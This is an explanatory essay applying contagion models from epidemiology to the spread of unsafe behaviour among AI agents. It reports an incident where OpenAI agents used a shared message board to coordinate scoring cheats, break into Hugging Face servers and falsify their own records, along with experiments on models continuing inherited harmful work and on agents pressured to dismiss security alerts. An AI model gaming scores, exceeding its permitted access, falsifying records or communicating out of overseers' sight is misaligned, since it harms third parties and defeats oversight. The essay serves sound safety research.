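In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy distinguished simple from complex contagion. In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to infect someone. If each contact independently infects with probability p, the chance of infection after n contacts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In complex contagion, people adopt a behaviour only after contact with several others who have adopted it. Centola and Macy expected complex contagion for risky or disputed behaviour, such as joining a protest, because people want confirmation from more than one source.

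R0 is a poor predictor of whether a complex contagion will spread. Suppose an agent copies an unsafe shortcut only after seeing two others use it. One case then causes no new cases, so R0 is zero, yet ten cases might be enough to spread the shortcut through the population. An operator who tested for spread by planting a single bad agent would not detect any.

An extra exponent, h, adds this effect to the SIS model. If y is the infected share of the population, then

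dy/dt = βy^h(1 − y) − vy

When h is 1, this is the ordinary SIS model. In an invented example where β is five times v, R0 is 5 and the infection settles at 80% of hosts, however few are infected at the start. With h at 2 and the same rates, the infection dies out if fewer than 28% of hosts are infected at the start and settles at 72% if more are. That 28% is a critical mass, the share of hosts that must already be infected before the infection can grow.

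### The message board at OpenAI

The best-documented case of unsafe behaviour spreading among real agents dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them joined in a break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents had used. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

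OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But they all downloaded software from the same internal repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours, 76 had. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

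Much of the traffic was about how to cheat the benchmark's scoring. This led to the attack, because agents hoped Hugging Face's servers held clues to how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

The board's growth does not look much like an epidemic. In the first three hours, the number of agents posting doubled about every half hour. Over the next three hours, the doubling time rose to almost six hours. Much of the later growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11.

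The decline also had outside causes. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended these runs but don't know what it was. The remaining agents had found little that helped with the scoring, and activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. The outbreak faded largely because its hosts disappeared, rather than because it ran short of susceptible agents.

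A plan spread from agent to agent, along with the belief that it was worth joining. This was not a jailbreak in the strict sense, since nobody wrote an input to get a model past a refusal, and OpenAI itself had assigned the hacking tasks. It was not a typical prompt injection either, because the agents knew that the messages came from other agents, although they may have treated some of them as instructions.

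### Infective stages outside the host

In Anderson and May's theory, the closest parallel to the board is anthrax, whose infective stages survive outside any host. A version of their equations for such infections, where P is the number of posts that agents can read, is

dP/dt = λY − μP

dY/dt = βXP − vY

Infected agents write posts at rate λ, posts disappear at rate μ, and susceptible agents pick up the behaviour from posts. (Anderson and May's version has another term, because animals use up the infective stages they take in. Agents do not use up a post by reading it.) As in the model where scientists catch ideas from articles, R0 is the number of posts per infected agent multiplied by the number of new infections per post:

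R0 = (λ/v) × (βN/μ)

If posts never disappear, μ is zero and R0 has no finite value, because a post can spread the behaviour for as long as new agents arrive to read it. This was roughly the case on the board, where Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to delete messages but none that succeeded.

The posts could therefore outlast the agents that wrote them. After July 13, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's method of signing messages. If the infection had passed only by direct contact, it would have ended with the last infected run.

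An operator can stop this kind of transmission by clearing the store of messages, without changing any agent. OpenAI did this on July 6, deliberately or not, when it replaced the repository with a fresh copy and wiped an earlier board. But little more than a day after the next experiments began, agents had set up two new boards, and the founder of the main one did not know about the other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had also communicated through the repository in May. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that those agents were also working on tasks that should have been impossible.

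### Why the agents joined

The impossible tasks made many agents susceptible at once. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot solve 30–40% of its tasks in the intended way. Agents with such tasks tended to look for a way to cheat, which led them to the repository and, through it, to the board. The transcripts suggest that many agents found the board because they searched the same place for the same reason. This is a simpler explanation than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that agents might have shared the board's location through a hidden channel.

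Joining the attack is a better test of contagion, because agents could see others taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The chance of an agent joining therefore rose within hours, apparently because the attack had begun to look useful.

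The agents' written reasoning supports this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labelled only 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to serve a goal they already had.

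Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. Centola and Macy's theory would predict the mention of peers, but a single remark is weak evidence. Nobody has measured whether agents that saw more participants were more likely to join.

The transcripts make it possible to distinguish copying from reinvention, which forum records rarely allow. For example, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a mailbox and decided to follow the convention.

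At least three agents seem to have succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records before the technique caught on. It spread after another agent posted a version with reusable code, and at least 96 transcripts show agents using such techniques. The quality of the instructions may have mattered more than the number of contacts, and a model with a single transmission rate, β, cannot represent differences in that quality.

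### Why the incident gives no R0

An agent on the board could read messages from many other agents before it joined the attack, so researchers cannot attribute its case to any one agent. The size of the susceptible population is also unclear. Wijk and colleagues could not publish exactly how many agents OpenAI launched, and their transcripts cover only agents that interacted with the board, so the data do not show what share of the agents that could have found the board actually found it.

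The infectious period is also hard to define, because an agent's posts stayed up after its run ended, whether it ran out of budget or was stopped. Many agents had the same kind of impossible task, so some would have tried to cheat without any contact with other agents.

The figure of over 90% comes closest to a quantity in the theory, the chance of adoption after exposure. It describes one occasion, and about 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have raised the figure. To calculate R0 from it, one would need to know how many other agents each participant brought in.

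### Taking over unfinished work

Experiments can control what an agent is exposed to. Wu and colleagues did this in RogueHandoff-20, the set of 20 test tasks behind their adoption figures. They had a Qwen model with weakened refusals start each harmful task, and stopped it after it requested the harmful action but before the action ran. They then gave another model this history as its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". A log that the second model could not alter recorded whether that model carried out the action.

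The same models also received ordinary tasks and, separately, the harmful request with no history. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model did harm.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A single exposure was often enough to pass on unsafe behaviour, as simple contagion requires. A model that refuses a direct request may still carry it out after taking over the work. In nine tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm after taking over the work but not when asked directly, and the reverse never happened. A model may assume that somebody has already approved the work, or it may complete the obvious next step. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

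The chance of adoption was far from fixed, however. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on two models with only part of the history.

| Share of the history supplied | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 5% | 0% |
| About 50% | 20% | 0% |
| About 75% | 5% | 0% |
| All of it | 40% | 85% |

Harm did not rise steadily with the amount of history. With a partial history, all six of GLM-5.3-Flash's harmful outcomes came from the 22 runs in which the history ended with a complete command, and none came from the 38 in which it broke off mid-text. This looks like a threshold, but it depends on the content of one message, whereas Centola and Macy's depends on how many people send it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no harmful outcomes with a partial history, but it never completed the task safely either. It timed out in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved, so the absence of harm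 does not show resistance.

The tests cover each task only once per model and condition. With no harm in 20 ordinary tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the tests show a large gap between inherited and spontaneous harm but don't establish how rare spontaneous harm is. A history presented as the model's own work may also influence it more than a message from an unfamiliar sender would.

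As noted earlier, the tests also stopped short of onward spread, which *AgentWorm* measured only for an attack designed to spread.

Such a history could also travel outside the shared networks described earlier. In some of the public test set-ups that Wu and colleagues audited, separate attempts shared application accounts, or a workspace where one attempt could overwrite another's results. Stored objects can connect runs that happen at different times, as the posts on OpenAI's message board did.

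### Populations under pressure

Distinguishing simple from complex contagion requires knowing how an agent's behaviour changes with the number of other agents that behave a certain way. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, measured this in populations of 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agents met in random pairs, remembered their last five meetings, and decided whether to escalate a security alert to a person or dismiss it. After 15 rounds, the experimenters replaced some agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss.

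From the attack-free rounds, Magistrali and Shani estimated g(d), the average chance that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners did. They then forecast the effect of k adversaries in a population of N. If honest agents dismiss at rate m, a remembered partner dismissed with probability

φ = ((N − k)m + k)/N

The number of dismissals in an agent's memory follows from φ, and g turns that number into a new dismissal rate. The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

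m = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5 − d) g(d)

The sum runs over d from 0 to 5, and C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d meetings out of five. For larger populations, they adjusted φ slightly so that an agent could not be its own partner.

| Agents | Adversaries | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate among honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 54% | 53% |
| 12 | 2 | 60% | 61% |
| 12 | 4 | 65% | 66% |
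| 12 | 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 24 | 12 | 71% | 68% |
| 48 | 24 | 71% | 67% |

The forecasts were good, though the test was not very demanding. A forecast counted as a success if it came within five percentage points of the result, and a constant guess of 65% would also have done so for two, four and five adversaries. In the larger populations, the forecasts were consistently a little too high.

The shape of g matters more here than forecast accuracy. A straight line did better than the measured curve in the tests across population sizes, so each additional dismissing partner had a roughly similar effect. A complex contagion would have shown a jump, and a steep enough jump could give the population two stable dismissal rates. A temporary attack could then move the population permanently from one rate to the other. The fitted curve allows only one stable rate, although the uncertainty in the estimate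 does not quite rule out a second.

The slope of the right-hand side of the forecast equation works much like an effective reproduction number. Without adversaries it is 0.47, so a chance rise of ten percentage points in dismissals leads to a further rise of about 4.7 points, then 2.2, and so on until the effect fades. The comparison is imperfect because honest agents dismissed this borderline alert about half the time anyway, so the population returns to that usual rate rather than to an uninfected state.

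Recovery went mostly as the single stable rate predicts. When the experimenters replaced six adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level in both cases. (With a different alert, the two durations led to results further apart than the researchers had set as their limit.)

Individual populations were less steady. In four runs, the experimenters waited until at least three quarters of honest agents had dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row, then removed the adversaries. All four populations left that state and later re-entered it.

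The content of the contacts also mattered. In another test, where a written rule prohibited dismissing the alert, honest agents dismissed it about 1% of the time, with or without six silent adversaries. When the same six adversaries also gave a reason for dismissing it, the rate rose to about 5%, though the clear rule kept this effect small.

Testing a single agent was an unreliable substitute for observing the population. For the borderline alert, Magistrali and Shani also estimated the response by showing one agent invented memories, which overestimated the population's normal dismissal rate by 18 percentage points. The adoption rates in RogueHandoff-20 also come from single agents with constructed histories, so they could similarly be too high or too low.

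The results apply to one small model instructed to conform. Under the prompt, the model gained 100 points for matching a partner's choice and lost 50 for differing. The researchers could not test the forecasts on models from three other families because those models' responses varied too little.

Magistrali and Shani also leave open whether a critical minority exists, but they cite research suggesting that one can. In experiments by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, committed minorities overturned conventions among language-model agents, and a model by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues predicts how large such a minority must be.

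### Alarm in a simulated crowd

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* tested for a critical mass by fitting the SIS equation with the exponent h. The best-fitting value was close to one, and the extra term did not improve the fit. A critical mass would have been unsurprising here, because Centola and Macy had listed emotional contagion among the reasons to expect complex contagion.

In the simulation, 24 agents left a building and gathered in a safe area, with one agent panicking at the start. The share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at about 22%. If alarm had needed a critical mass like the 28% in the example above, it would have died out. Fitted separately, 19 of the 20 runs gave an R0 above one, with a median of 1.4. The final share of alarmed agents ranged from 0 to 76% across runs, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular crowd will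 end up.

Some of the alarm may have come from the situation rather than from other agents. In a shorter version of the evacuation, alarm among an agent's neighbours predicted a worse mood at its next step. That link disappeared when the analysis compared moments within the same run, so agents may have been reacting to the same events. In a calm public square the link held within runs, but agents there rarely saw anyone alarmed. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is hard to interpret for the same reason, because agents given the same impossible task can behave similarly with or without contact.

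An exponent near one for the whole crowd also doesn't exclude thresholds in individual agents. The experimenters gave the agents different personalities, and the mix affected whether an ambiguous alarm turned into panic. If some agents become alarmed after seeing one frightened neighbour and others only after seeing three or four, their responses can average out to nearly a straight line. A population of identical agents could show a much sharper threshold.
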